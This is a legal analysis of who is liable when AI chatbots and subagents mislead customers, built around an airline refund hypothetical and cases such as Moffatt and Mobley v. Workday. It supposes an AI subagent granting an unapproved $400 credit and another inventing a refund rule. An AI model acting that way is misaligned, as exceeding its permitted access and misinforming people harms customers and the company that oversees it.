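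Ratification fits Version B more easily, because the vendor is a company. If its tool quotes an outdated refund rule in the airline's name, the vendor resembles the collectors who called on behalf of USA Funds. The airline could ratify the quotation even if the vendor had no authority to give it. In Version C, the airline cannot ratify the travel blogger's statement, whatever its staff do, because the blogger never claimed to speak for the airline.

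Ratification also ordinarily releases the legal agent from the principal's claims. In a 1972 case, the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had ratified forgeries connected with a loan could not keep the $30,000 that a jury had awarded her against a man named Rodrigues. An airline that approves its vendor's wrong refund quotations may lose the right to recover the money from the vendor. According to DeMott, American law makes an exception for a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss, so the airline should record its reasons when it pays.

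### What a company knows from its logs

A company that deploys an assistant usually has a record of every answer, but it cannot choose to accept a promise in a conversation that nobody there has read. Kolt argues that monitoring may not work well for AI systems that operate at unprecedented speed and scale. A company whose assistant holds 50,000 conversations a week therefore has a fair excuse for leaving most of them unread, and is not being wilfully ignorant.

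Logs can prove that someone did look, though. In *IO Moonwalkers v. Banc of America Merchant Services*, a North Carolina company denied having seen a contract for card payment services and said an employee must have signed it electronically without permission. Orrick's *Electronic contracting tools provide evidence and records necessary to undermine opposing affidavits* (2018) reports that the signature service's records showed someone had viewed the emails sent to the company's address and opened the link to the contract. The court held that the company had ratified the contract by its conduct, even if the signature was unauthorised. A helpdesk system that records which employee opened which conversation could give the airline's customer the same kind of proof.

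Automated monitors are harder to classify. Suppose the airline's monitor compares the assistant's answers with the refund rules and flags the $400 promise. If no employee opens the alert, no person knows about it, and one unopened alert probably proves little. But suppose a manager knows that the monitor flags dozens of refund promises every week, never looks at them, and keeps collecting fares from the customers who received them. Under the reasoning in *Henderson*, a jury could find that he knew he lacked the facts and went ahead anyway. The excuse about scale is weaker here because the monitor has already picked out the conversations that someone should read.

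A company that doesn't monitor its assistant receives no warnings, so it can benefit from ignorance under the ratification rule, as the Supreme Court objected in *Hydrolevel*. The doctrine of wilful ignorance only partly solves this problem, because it still requires some fact that should have made the company suspicious. If the company has arranged to learn nothing, the customer is better off arguing that the assistant's words were the company's own.

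The airline's knowledge is easiest to prove when an employee has read the conversation, but that does not settle whether the airline has consented. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement, a principal generally has notice of what its legal agents know if the information matters to their work. If a support worker who handles refunds reads the conversation, the airline has notice of the $400. But it has not accepted the $400 unless she, or someone else who learns of it, has the power to grant credits and lets it stand.

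### The credit that staff left in place

Suppose that in Version D the AI subagent adds a $400 credit to the customer's account, payable if she cancels within 90 days, and she buys the $900 ticket because of it. The next day, a supervisor who can approve credits sees the entry, reads the conversation and decides that removing the credit isn't worth the trouble. Six weeks later the customer cancels, and the airline deletes the credit.

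The supervisor knew the material facts and had the power to decide, so the dispute would be about whether doing nothing showed consent. Under the Restatement, failing to object can amount to approval when the agent is likely to take it that way. An AI subagent does not draw that conclusion from an entry left in a database, but the customer can, because the credit remains visible in her account. The UNC School of Government's *516.15 Agency Ratification*, a North Carolina model jury instruction, expressly allows ratification by silence. Harris's *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court* traces how silence came to bind principals who had never personally consented, using fifteen Supreme Court cases.

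The airline's decision to keep the fare strengthens the customer's case, though less than it first seems. Its booking system had authority to sell the ticket, so the airline can argue that it was entitled to the $900 regardless of the credit. DeMott accepts that a principal may have an independent claim to a benefit, in which case keeping it is weak evidence of ratification. The customer can reply that the airline knew she had bought the ticket because of the credit, so the two formed one transaction that it had to accept or reject as a whole. That reply would fail if she had received the credit a week after paying.

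Courts have sometimes been strict with companies that accept part of a bargain. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Froug, Smulian & Co. v. Outcault Advertising Company* (1914), a business knew its agent had signed an advertising contract but did not know all the terms, and it accepted some of the benefits. The court held it to the whole contract. The supervisor in Version D knew much more, and could have avoided the problem by telling the customer on Tuesday that the credit was a mistake and offering her a refund.

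On these facts, a court willing to apply ratification to a program should find that the company ratified the promise, and the customer would recover the $400. The case would be much weaker if the supervisor had seen only a line in a list of credits, with no sign of who had issued the credit or why.

She also has a fallback argument that does not depend on consent. Under section 2.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a person who knows that someone is mistaken about an agent's authority, and that others might act on the mistake, can be liable for failing to take reasonable steps to correct it. She must have relied on the credit after the supervisor saw it, for example by letting a free cancellation period expire on Wednesday. The section refers to a transaction by an "actor", so the airline could again object that a program is not an actor.

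### Three companies that found a mistake

Air Canada did not ratify its chatbot's answer. It refused the refund, and admitting to "misleading words" is different from agreeing to honour them. The best argument for ratification is that the airline kept the full fare, but the outbound flight had taken place by the time Moffatt applied for the lower price. In *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), the Arkansas Supreme Court held that a principal had not ratified a purchase when he used and sold some property before learning that his agent had exceeded his authority, because he could no longer give the property back. The comparison is imperfect because Air Canada could have returned some of the money.

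Aesthetify, the defendant in the Hamm case, is the clearest example of a company that did not ratify its chatbot's statements, since it switched the chatbot off as soon as it received the warning. It still lost, because correcting a statement quickly prevents ratification but does not remove liability that already exists on another ground.

Desai and Riedl cite a *New York Times* report of 2 April 2026 about the third company, an online business that an entrepreneur ran with AI tools, including for customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them, and he kept testing it to prevent further errors. Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* (2026) identifies the business as Medvi, Matthew Gallagher's telehealth company in Los Angeles, which sells weight-loss drugs. The newspaper's account may be too favourable to him. Techdirt's *The New York Times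 Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* criticises its profile for passing over serious problems at Medvi, such as advertisements with apparently AI-generated doctors and patients.

If the account is accurate, this is the only one of the three reactions that amounts to ratification, subject to the same doubt about whether a program's act can be ratified at all. Gallagher knew the prices were wrong and sold at them anyway. That commits him to the quotations he honoured, but his continued testing suggests that he was not accepting future errors in advance. Still, DeMott notes that a principal who repeatedly lets an agent's unauthorised acts stand may give the agent actual or apparent authority for similar acts later. A customer who had twice bought at the misquoted price would have good reason to believe the third quotation.

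## Vicarious liability, negligence and the missing human wrongdoer

Ratification depends on what the airline's staff decided after they learned of a mistake. An employer can also be liable when its managers knew nothing and did nothing wrong, because an employee was careless at work. If a human clerk had told the customer about the $400 without checking, she could have claimed her $250 loss from the airline on that basis alone. The claim is harder to make when an AI assistant gave her the information, because the rule requires a person who did something wrong.

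### An employer pays for an employee's carelessness

Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another person's wrong. Its best-known form is the employer's liability for employees, which American lawyers call *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Under section 2.04 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an employer is liable for torts employees commit within the scope of their employment. The customer has to show that the clerk committed a tort, in this case negligent misrepresentation, and that he did so as part of his job. She doesn't have to show that the airline hired, trained or supervised him badly.

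Section 7.07 defines who is an employee and when an employee acts within the scope of employment. A legal agent is an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, how they do the work. Employees act within the scope of employment when they do work the employer assigned or follow a course of conduct the employer controls. They act outside it when they follow an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A clerk who misquotes a refund at the ticket desk is within the scope of his employment, even if the airline had told him never to discuss refunds, because he is still doing his job. A clerk who sells a customer his own old car during his lunch break is outside it because he is acting for himself.

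Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* explains that an employer is liable without being at fault because people who choose to act through others should not escape the consequences of that choice. An airline that answers thousands of questions through its clerks benefits from their work, so it also bears the cost of their occasional wrong answers. The clerk is also liable, as H2O's casebook chapter *Tort Liability* (2025) points out, but most customers would rather sue the airline.

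### Torts committed with apparent authority

An employer may not be vicariously liable for a dishonest clerk under the scope-of-employment test. If an airline clerk sells a customer a $50 "refund guarantee" that the airline has never offered and keeps the money, the airline could argue that he acted outside the scope of his employment because he served no purpose of the airline.

Section 7.08 covers this case by making a principal liable when a legal agent uses apparent authority to commit or conceal a tort. In H2O's example, a shop owner tells customers that an assistant will help them with a bike sale, and the assistant says the bike is made of pure vibranium, a fictional metal. The owner is liable for the fraud because the assistant used the position the owner gave him to commit it. The airline put the clerk behind its ticket desk, so it would be liable for the $50 if the customer reasonably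 believed he could sell such a guarantee. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Hydrolevel*, where the engineering society's liability did not depend on whether its volunteers had meant to benefit it.

Unlike section 7.07, this section doesn't require an employee, so it can apply when a contractor speaks for the company. It suits false statements especially well because a victim of a lie has usually relied on the liar's apparent position. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other lawyers about the Canadian case, Hoyle applied the same idea to chatbots. He wrote that even if Air Canada's chatbot were a separate person, the airline gave it apparent authority to answer customers when it put the chatbot on the website.

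A company therefore gains little by calling its chatbot a separate person, because the company would then probably be liable under a rule like section 7.08.

### A tort with nobody to commit it

Sections 7.07 and 7.08 both apply only when someone other than the principal has committed a tort. In Version A, an AI subagent finds no refund rule and makes one up. A program owes no legal duties, so it cannot breach a duty of care, and there is no tort for which the airline could be vicariously liable.

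Calling the subagent an employee would not remove this obstacle, because the court would still have to find the subagent careless, meaning that it fell short of what a reasonable person would have done. Gabison and Xian point out that negligent hiring and negligent supervision do not have this problem, because they are claims about the principal's own conduct. The customer can bring a version of them without proving that the program did anything legally wrong.

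*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) raises a different objection, based on control. In its example, an AI system screens job applicants by itself. The system's behaviour may reflect neither the company's policy nor any employee's intention, so the company may lack the control that employer's liability requires. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Section 7.07 requires a right to control how the work is done, not an ability to predict it. No employer can predict everything a clerk will say. An airline can rewrite an assistant's instructions or switch it off within minutes, so it has more control over the assistant than over its staff.

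*Acting with AI* (2026) compares a system that drifts away from its task with an employee on a "frolic" or a "detour". A driver who goes ten minutes out of his way to buy lunch is on a detour, and his employer is still liable if he hits someone. If he takes the van to the seaside for the weekend, he is on a frolic and the employer is not liable. This rule would protect a company most when its AI assistant behaved most strangely. The comparison also fits poorly because an employee on a frolic is pursuing his own purposes, while an AI subagent that invents a refund rule is still working on the airline's task. The paper combines the comparison with strict product liability, which rarely helps a customer who has only lost money.

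### What the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded

The most detailed treatment of these questions comes from England, where the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026, after a public consultation in January and February. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a leading judge, chairs the taskforce, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Six lawyers drafted the statement and consulted eight outside experts, whom LawtechUK lists on its project page.

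The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately, under the private law of England and Wales. It has no legal force, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, so this one is likely to influence them too.

The taskforce took the strict view that no one can be vicariously liable for an AI tool. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises its reasoning, a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI tool is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

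This makes vicarious liability depend, oddly, on whether an employee passes on the AI tool's answer. Suppose a clerk types a customer's question into the tool and reads out the $400 answer without checking it. The clerk was careless, so the airline is liable. The airline then removes the clerk and lets customers use the tool themselves. The next customer gets the same false answer, but no employee carelessly passed it on, so she needs another legal route.

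One such route is a non-delegable duty, under which a party must make sure that proper care is taken, whoever does the work. The final statement discusses these duties, though the draft did not. The taskforce's examples include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Mishcon de Reya reports that the party owing the duty is likely to be liable for harm the AI causes, even if that party was not negligent in using the AI. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), a National Health Service trust could not escape liability for a faulty diagnostic tool by blaming the developer, though it could claim a contribution from the developer afterwards.

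For patients, these duties come close to vicarious liability but don't require an employee to have done wrong. They probably do little for the airline's customer, because English courts have recognised them mainly where one party is responsible for another's physical safety, and a wrong refund answer costs her only money.

The taskforce's treatment of chatbots is more useful to her. No English court has decided whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a legal person, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). The taskforce suggests that a company could be responsible for a chatbot's answers if it holds the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf, expressly or impliedly represents that the answers are correct, or adopts an answer. A business may represent that a chatbot is authorised by putting it on its website, and Slaughter and May report that a court would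 then probably treat the answers as the business's own or as made on its behalf. Someone who passes on AI output as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about whether it is true, is probably not responsible for it.

The airline's customer should therefore be able to show that the airline made the statement, but in a negligence claim she must also show that somebody was careless. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The airline would struggle to argue that a wrong answer about refunds was unforeseeable. But the passage concerns causation, and the taskforce's starting point is that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls". If nobody at the airline was careless, the customer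 would bear the $250 loss herself unless she had another kind of claim.

### Carelessness before the conversation starts

Without a careless clerk, the customer has to look for a careless decision by the people who chose, configured or tested the system. The taskforce suggests that courts focus on decisions about design, testing and deployment instead of on the false answer itself. Section 7.05 of the Restatement has a comparable rule for human agents, making a principal liable for carelessness in selecting, training, retaining or supervising them. H2O gives the example of a pizza shop that hires a driver known to drive blindfolded.

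In Version A, the customer could argue that nobody had told the AI subagent what to do when it found no refund rule. She could also argue that nobody had tested the assistant with refund questions before launch, or that nobody had set up a check of refund figures against the conditions of carriage.

The airline doesn't have to prevent every error. American courts sometimes judge care using Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a person is careless to omit a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If the airline's assistant wrongly promises refunds to ten customers a week and each loses $250, customers lose $130,000 a year.

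| Precaution | Cost per year | Loss prevented per year | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic check that catches nine of the ten errors | $20,000 | $117,000 | Yes |
| An employee who reads every refund answer and catches the tenth | $60,000 | $13,000 | No |

An airline that buys only the automatic check has taken reasonable care under the formula, so the one customer a week who still loses $250 can't recover it in negligence. If a careless clerk had given her the same answer, the airline would have had to pay under vicarious liability, however well it had trained the clerk.

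Proving carelessness is also expensive. According to Enyo Law, the useful evidence includes the system's logs, the model's documentation and the testing records, and the airline holds most of it. The taskforce expects experts to fill some of the gaps by experiment. An expert could put the customer's question to the assistant a thousand times. If it promised a refund 300 times, the airline would have trouble claiming it had tested the assistant properly, whereas a single wrong answer would support the airline. A customer seeking $250 would not pay for such an experiment, but a consumer association or a large group of customers might.

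The customer must also prove causation, meaning that better precautions would have prevented the answer she received. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares this problem with medical malpractice, where a patient might have fared badly even with the right treatment. If the missing check would have caught nine errors in ten, it would probably have caught hers, which is normally enough in a civil case, but she would ordinarily lose if it would have caught only three in ten.

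The standard of reasonable care also changes over time. The taskforce thinks a professional could be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. One of its examples is an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a very large set of similar transactions. By the same reasoning, once most airlines check their assistants' refund figures automatically, an airline that doesn't will struggle to argue that it took reasonable care.

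### How close courts have come to strict liability

Courts have not yet examined a deployer's testing in this much detail. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal inferred a lack of care from little more than the false answer, and Air Canada offered no evidence to the contrary. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (Sookman, 2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about preprogrammed tools.

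In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street, and the court held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows if people take care. A chatbot's false answer about its airline's fares is similar, since the correct rule was on the airline's website and the chatbot only had to repeat it. But the comparison is weaker for a language model, because even a well-tested one gives some wrong answers. One false answer after a thousand correct ones therefore does not show that anyone neglected testing.

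The Hamm court did not need to make such an inference, because an injunction under the Unfair Competition Act does not depend on fault. Damages under the act require intent or negligence, so a patient who sued Aesthetify for the cost of a treatment would have to prove one or the other. The judges' remark that the company should have expected the question and tested the answer would help the patient prove negligence.

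DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the two cases may indicate a trend towards "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what their chatbots say on their own websites. This is a fair description of the results, since neither company avoided liability by proving that it had been careful, but it rests on thin evidence as a prediction. Air Canada did not try to prove that it had been careful, and care was irrelevant to the injunction against Aesthetify. In the case about the promise of 100,000 yuan, the court in Hangzhou did examine the operator's precautions and found that the operator was not at fault. That chatbot was not answering customers for a seller, so the case is not a direct counterexample, but it shows that a court can take precautions into account.

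The size of the claim may matter more than the doctrine. Few companies will pay engineers to testify about their testing in a dispute over a few hundred dollars, so small claims will often end as *Moffatt* did. If a business lost millions because of a chatbot's answer, the defendant would have a strong reason to present its test records.

Two older rules already come close to what DLA Piper describes. Under one, a party that breaks a contract is usually liable no matter how careful it was. So if the refund was a term of the customer's ticket, the airline owes her $400 even if it tested the assistant thoroughly.

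The other is England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, which applies when a false statement persuades someone to make a contract with the party responsible for it. That party must pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it. Nobody at the airline believed there was a $400 refund, so on a literal reading the defence fails even if the airline tested its assistant thoroughly. A court might hesitate to adopt that reading, since the drafters had human speakers in mind, but the wording gives an English customer a stronger initial case than ordinary negligence does.

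### Judging the program as if it were a clerk

Several scholars want to apply something like employer's liability to AI, so that companies answer for their programs much as they do for their clerks. Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so those rules could shield the people who use the programs from liability.

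Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards instead. The law could presume that a program intended the foreseeable results of what it did, or it could compare the program's conduct with that of a reasonable person. In either case, the people and companies using the program would be responsible. The law often makes allowances for what people honestly believed, partly because harsher rules would frighten them into silence, but that reason doesn't apply to software.

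They also argue that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI one. This is the most useful part of the proposal for the airline's customer. A court could apply it by asking whether a clerk who gave the same answer with the same information would have been careless. The results differ from those of an ordinary negligence claim.

| Version | Possible carelessness by the airline's staff | A clerk who did the same |
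|---|---|---|
| A: an AI subagent makes up a rule | Nobody tested what happens when no rule exists | Careless, because he invented a rule |
| B: a vendor's tool returns an old rule | Nobody checked that the tool was up to date | Probably not careless, because the airline gave him the tool |
| C: an AI subagent copies a stranger's web page | Somebody let the assistant search the open web for the airline's own rules | Careless, because he trusted a travel blog |
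| D: an AI subagent grants a credit without permission | Somebody gave it access to credits without a limit | At fault, because he ignored the limits of his job |

The comparison with a clerk makes the customer's case much easier to prove in Versions A, C and D, since she needs little more than the record of one conversation. Without the comparison, she has to investigate how the airline built and tested the system. In Version B the comparison favours the airline, and she would have to show that its staff were careless about the system.

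For defamation, however, Ayres and Balkin say that a language model is more like a badly designed product than a careless journalist, so its designers should be liable if they were negligent in designing or training it. The one customer a week whom the automatic check misses recovers her $250 if the court compares the assistant with a clerk, but nothing if it looks only at the design.

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, defends strict liability for AI accidents in general. Lior reviews the other comparisons scholars have suggested, including products, animals, slaves and "electronic persons", and argues that they all reduce to the same structure, in which the AI is like a "judgment-proof" agent, one who cannot pay a judgment, so a human principal has to pay instead. The principal is also the one who can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system.

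Under strict liability the airline would still buy the automatic check and still not hire the reader, because paying $13,000 a year in compensation is cheaper than paying a $60,000 salary. But it would bear the $13,000 loss itself instead of leaving it with customers, and would have to count that sum when deciding whether the assistant was worth running. This is a good argument for strict liability, though the rule is stricter than vicarious liability, the doctrine it borrows from. An employer is vicariously liable only for an employee's torts, so the airline would have to compensate a customer misinformed by a carefully built assistant but not one misinformed by a careful clerk.

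Brady's *Beyond Respondeat Superior* discusses a similar idea from the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat an algorithm as a company's employee for liability purposes if the company substantially controls and benefits from it. An airline's assistant plainly meets both conditions. A vendor's refund tool meets the second, but control over it is split between the vendor and the airline.

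Kolt is more cautious. He treats agency law as a guide to when those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents should be liable, and he doubts that foreseeability is the right test for systems this unpredictable. He also argues that applying the higher standard for agents with special skills to AI might lead large developers such as OpenAI and Google to leave specialised systems to companies with fewer resources, which would build less reliable ones. This concern applies less to deployers, because an airline has to answer questions about its refunds whichever kind of model it uses, and customers can expect it to know its own rules.

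Not everyone thinks the law needs such an extension. Gervais and Nay include employer's liability among the doctrines that already attribute an AI system's conduct to people, but the taskforce's reasoning suggests this is too optimistic, at least in England. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, thinks ordinary negligence suits large general-purpose models better than the alternatives do, partly because it takes into account the benefits a risky activity brings to others. That is a reason for leniency towards a developer whose model helps millions of other people, but it is less persuasive for an airline that deploys an assistant mainly to save money on its own customer service.

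### Agency law as a specification for engineers

Desai and Riedl think these proposals start in the wrong place because agency law relies on penalties, which do not deter software. They criticise Ayres and Balkin for writing as if a program could be negligent or intend something, although they recognise that the two are really asking which humans should be responsible. They criticise Kolt for focusing on harm to principals and neglecting the third parties whom agency law also protects.

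They would use agency law as a specification, a list of "harms to avoid and goals to meet", and leave engineers to satisfy it by technical means. Many of those means depend on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program can request an action from another and have the request rejected. In Version D, the airline could instruct its AI subagent never to grant credits without permission. A better design would have the credit service reject every request that lacks a supervisor's approval, so that the subagent could not issue an unapproved credit even if it ignored its instructions. The British shop whose chatbot agreed to an 80% discount had a similar safeguard, since its ordering system rejected the code.

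An interface can block an action much more easily than it can block a false statement. In Versions A, B and C, the assistant issues no credit and only tells the customer something false. The airline could reduce the danger by letting the assistant quote only figures from an approved refund service, but the assistant could still describe the conditions wrongly.

A specification also doesn't settle who pays when the design fails, but it could help a court decide whether the design was careful. The law requires legal agents to stay within their authority, follow instructions and keep the principal informed, and an engineer can turn each of these duties into a limit, a test or a log. If the airline let an AI subagent issue credits of any size when a simple limit in the credit service would have prevented it, the customer could point to that specific decision as careless.

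## Subagents, outside tools and vendors: who answers for which part

If an airline rents its refund tool from a vendor and the tool misleads a customer, she will usually complain to the airline, the only company she has dealt with. The airline may pay her and then try to recover the money from the vendor. Her claim against the airline depends on attribution, authority, contract or carelessness. The airline's claim against the vendor depends mostly on the agreement between the two companies, which ordinarily cannot reduce her rights. An airline that owes her $400 may therefore recover all, part or none of it from the vendor.

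### Legal subagents

Agency law has long covered agents who appoint agents of their own. Suppose an airline appoints a travel agency to sell its tickets, and the agency hires a call centre to answer the phones. The agency is the airline's legal agent. Under section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the call centre is a legal subagent if the agency had actual or apparent authority to appoint it. The call centre then acts for both the agency and the airline.

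If the call centre sells a ticket within its authority, the contract binds the airline and not the agency. Section 2351 of the California Civil Code protects the agency by providing that an agent who lawfully appoints a sub-agent is "not responsible to third persons" for the sub-agent's acts. But Section 3.15 makes the agency responsible to the airline for what the call centre does, even if the agency itself made no mistake.

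The agency chose the call centre, agreed its terms and can dismiss it, while the airline may not know its name. Without the rule, the agency could escape its duties by passing the work to someone else. The requirement of authority also protects the airline, which may have picked the agency for its reputation and may not want strangers selling its tickets.

Although an orchestrator that hands the refund question to an AI subagent resembles the travel agency, neither model is a person, so the orchestrator cannot appoint anyone or owe the airline compensation. If the airline runs both models, it bears the responsibility the agency would have borne and has nobody to recover from.

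The airline can still use the rule about authority as a design limit within its own system, by listing the components that its orchestrator may call. A customer can't see that list, so her claim doesn't depend on it, but the list could matter if she accuses the airline of negligence. Gabison and Xian suggest that a company's choice of its original AI system could count as negligent selection. If that system then picks other AI systems, they think negligent supervision is the more likely claim. An airline that lets its orchestrator add components from an open marketplace would have many to supervise.

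### Vendors that act for the airline and vendors that sell to it

The full rule on legal subagents can apply when outside companies run the components, but only if somebody in the chain is a legal agent, and many vendors are not. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has broken the duty of loyalty, because everything an agent does in that role must benefit the principal. A shop that buys widgets for $9,000 and sells them for $10,000 is not the buyer's agent and can keep the profit.

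A vendor that sells access to refund software usually owes the airline what the contract promises and may otherwise look after its own interests. A vendor that agrees to handle refund requests in the airline's name, following the airline's instructions, looks more like a legal agent. If so, section 8.09 of the Restatement would require it to stay within its authority and obey lawful instructions, whether or not the contract mentioned either duty. Software contracts often state that neither side is the other's agent. Courts give such a clause some weight but also look at how the parties work together.

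Whether a vendor is a legal subagent matters most when there are several vendors. Suppose a contractor runs the airline's whole customer service as its legal agent, with permission to bring in other firms. If the contractor hires FareCheck, the invented refund company, to act for the airline on refunds, FareCheck is a legal subagent, and the contractor answers to the airline for FareCheck's outdated rule. If the airline subscribes to FareCheck directly, the contractor owes nothing for FareCheck's error unless the contractor's own contract covers it. If FareCheck only sells the contractor software, it is not a legal subagent, and the airline has to rely on what the contractor promised about the finished service.

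These distinctions matter less to a complainant under German competition law. Under section 8(2) of the Unfair Competition Act, a business owner is subject to an injunction when an employee or representative breaks the act while working for the business, even if the owner chose that person carefully. This rule made Aesthetify liable for its chatbot contractor in the Hamm case.

Section 8(2) covers demands to stop or undo a violation, but not damages. German courts also look for a representative who is part of the business's organisation and under its decisive influence. A firm that builds a chatbot to order fits that description much better than a developer that supplies the same model to thousands of customers.

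### Following the $400 back along the chain

In Version A, an AI subagent made up the refund rule. The airline is liable to the customer and will often have no one else to recover the money from. If a contractor built the assistant under a contract requiring reasonable skill, the airline could have a claim against it for not telling the subagent what to do when it found no rule. A claim against the model's developer would be harder, because developers' terms commonly warn that answers may be wrong, and the developer had no part in deciding that the model should discuss refunds.

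Version B gives the airline its best claim because FareCheck's tool returned an outdated rule. But the airline has to show that FareCheck had promised to keep the rules current. If the contract required the airline to send in changes and it didn't, the airline is at fault.

In Version C, the false rule came from a stranger's travel blog. The blogger wrote for other travellers and owed the airline no duty to be right. The company that supplied the search tool also has a good defence, because the tool found a real page and reported its contents accurately. The airline will bear the loss unless a contractor had promised to restrict the search to the airline's own pages.

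### Contribution, indemnities and insurance

Without a useful contract, a company that has paid a claim may be able to seek contribution, a share of the cost from someone else liable for the same loss. If a court placed 60% of the responsibility on FareCheck, an airline that had paid the customer $250 would get $150 back. Contribution works well for injuries, such as those a faulty diagnostic tool might cause at an NHS trust. It is less reliable here because FareCheck must itself be liable to the customer. She lost only money and never dealt with FareCheck, so many courts would find that it owed her no duty of care. American contribution rules are also mostly limited to torts, which would be a problem if the airline had paid $400 for breaking a contract. England's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 covers both tort and contract claims.

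The airline will therefore usually rely on its contract with FareCheck, including any indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses. Suppose FareCheck's outdated rule reaches 500 customers and the airline owes each of them $400, or $200,000 in all. With an unlimited indemnity for errors in its rules, FareCheck would bear the whole $200,000. But software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. If the airline pays FareCheck $60,000 a year, it would recover $60,000 and bear the other $140,000. Many indemnities also cover only claims that the software infringes a copyright or patent. The airline would then have to prove an ordinary breach of contract, and the cap would probably still apply.

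FareCheck may have the same problem with its own suppliers. If its tool relies on a language model from a developer whose contract caps liability at $5,000, FareCheck can pass on very little of its $60,000.

Gabison and Xian think that contracts are the best place to settle these risks, provided that courts and legislators first make clear who is liable. They rely on the Coase theorem, which holds that if people can bargain easily and the law is clear, they will tend to shift a risk to whoever can deal with it most cheaply. FareCheck can update a rule more cheaply than the airline can check it, so a sensible contract would put this loss on FareCheck. A large airline might negotiate such terms, but a small hotel that signs up for the same tool online usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract, even if the vendor could have avoided the error more cheaply.

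Insurance may cover some of the rest. General liability policies mainly pay for injury and property damage, so a company worried about wrong refund answers would look to professional liability insurance, often called errors and omissions insurance. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These exclusions probably change little for refunds, which such policies rarely covered, but they matter more for defamation claims like Starbuck's, which the policies usually do cover.

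### A vendor sued as the employers' agent

The airline might pursue its vendor after paying the customer, but in *Mobley v. Workday*, people affected by a vendor's software are suing the vendor directly. Workday supplies software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

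Workday argued that the discrimination laws did not apply to a software vendor. Those laws cover employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that an outside company can be such an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally carry out themselves. Rejecting applicants is plainly such a function. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she had to take the allegations of the plaintiff, Mobley, as true.

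Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from human screeners. She pointed to a 1982 case in which a benefits administrator was held liable for pension calculations that favoured men. If using software made a difference, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations. But she accepted that many vendors are not agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, neither the maker of the spreadsheet nor the provider of the email service that sends the rejections has taken part in the decision.

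She also tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges without the knowledge of the employers who use it. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so unless the vendor counts as their agent, it seems nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The agent in Lin's ruling is Workday, a company, so the ruling is compatible with the Restatement's view that a program cannot be a legal agent. The ruling also does not release the employers. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes an employment lawyer who says the federal agency that enforces these laws holds employers liable for their vendors' mistakes.

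Lin's distinction would be useful in the airline case. A FareCheck tool that decides how much each customer gets back resembles Workday's screening software as Mobley describes it, while a database that merely stores the airline's rules resembles the spreadsheet. But Lin was interpreting statutes that mention agents, and negligent misrepresentation law has no such clause. The customer could sue FareCheck only if it had committed a tort against her, and, as before, it may have owed her no duty.

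In May 2025, the court ruled that Mobley had met the low bar for a preliminary collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed applicants from other states to bring claims under California law because Workday had allegedly acted "from its California headquarters", according to Miller's *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (2026). She also kept a claim that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment to identify people with disabilities, and dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, Sellers reports.

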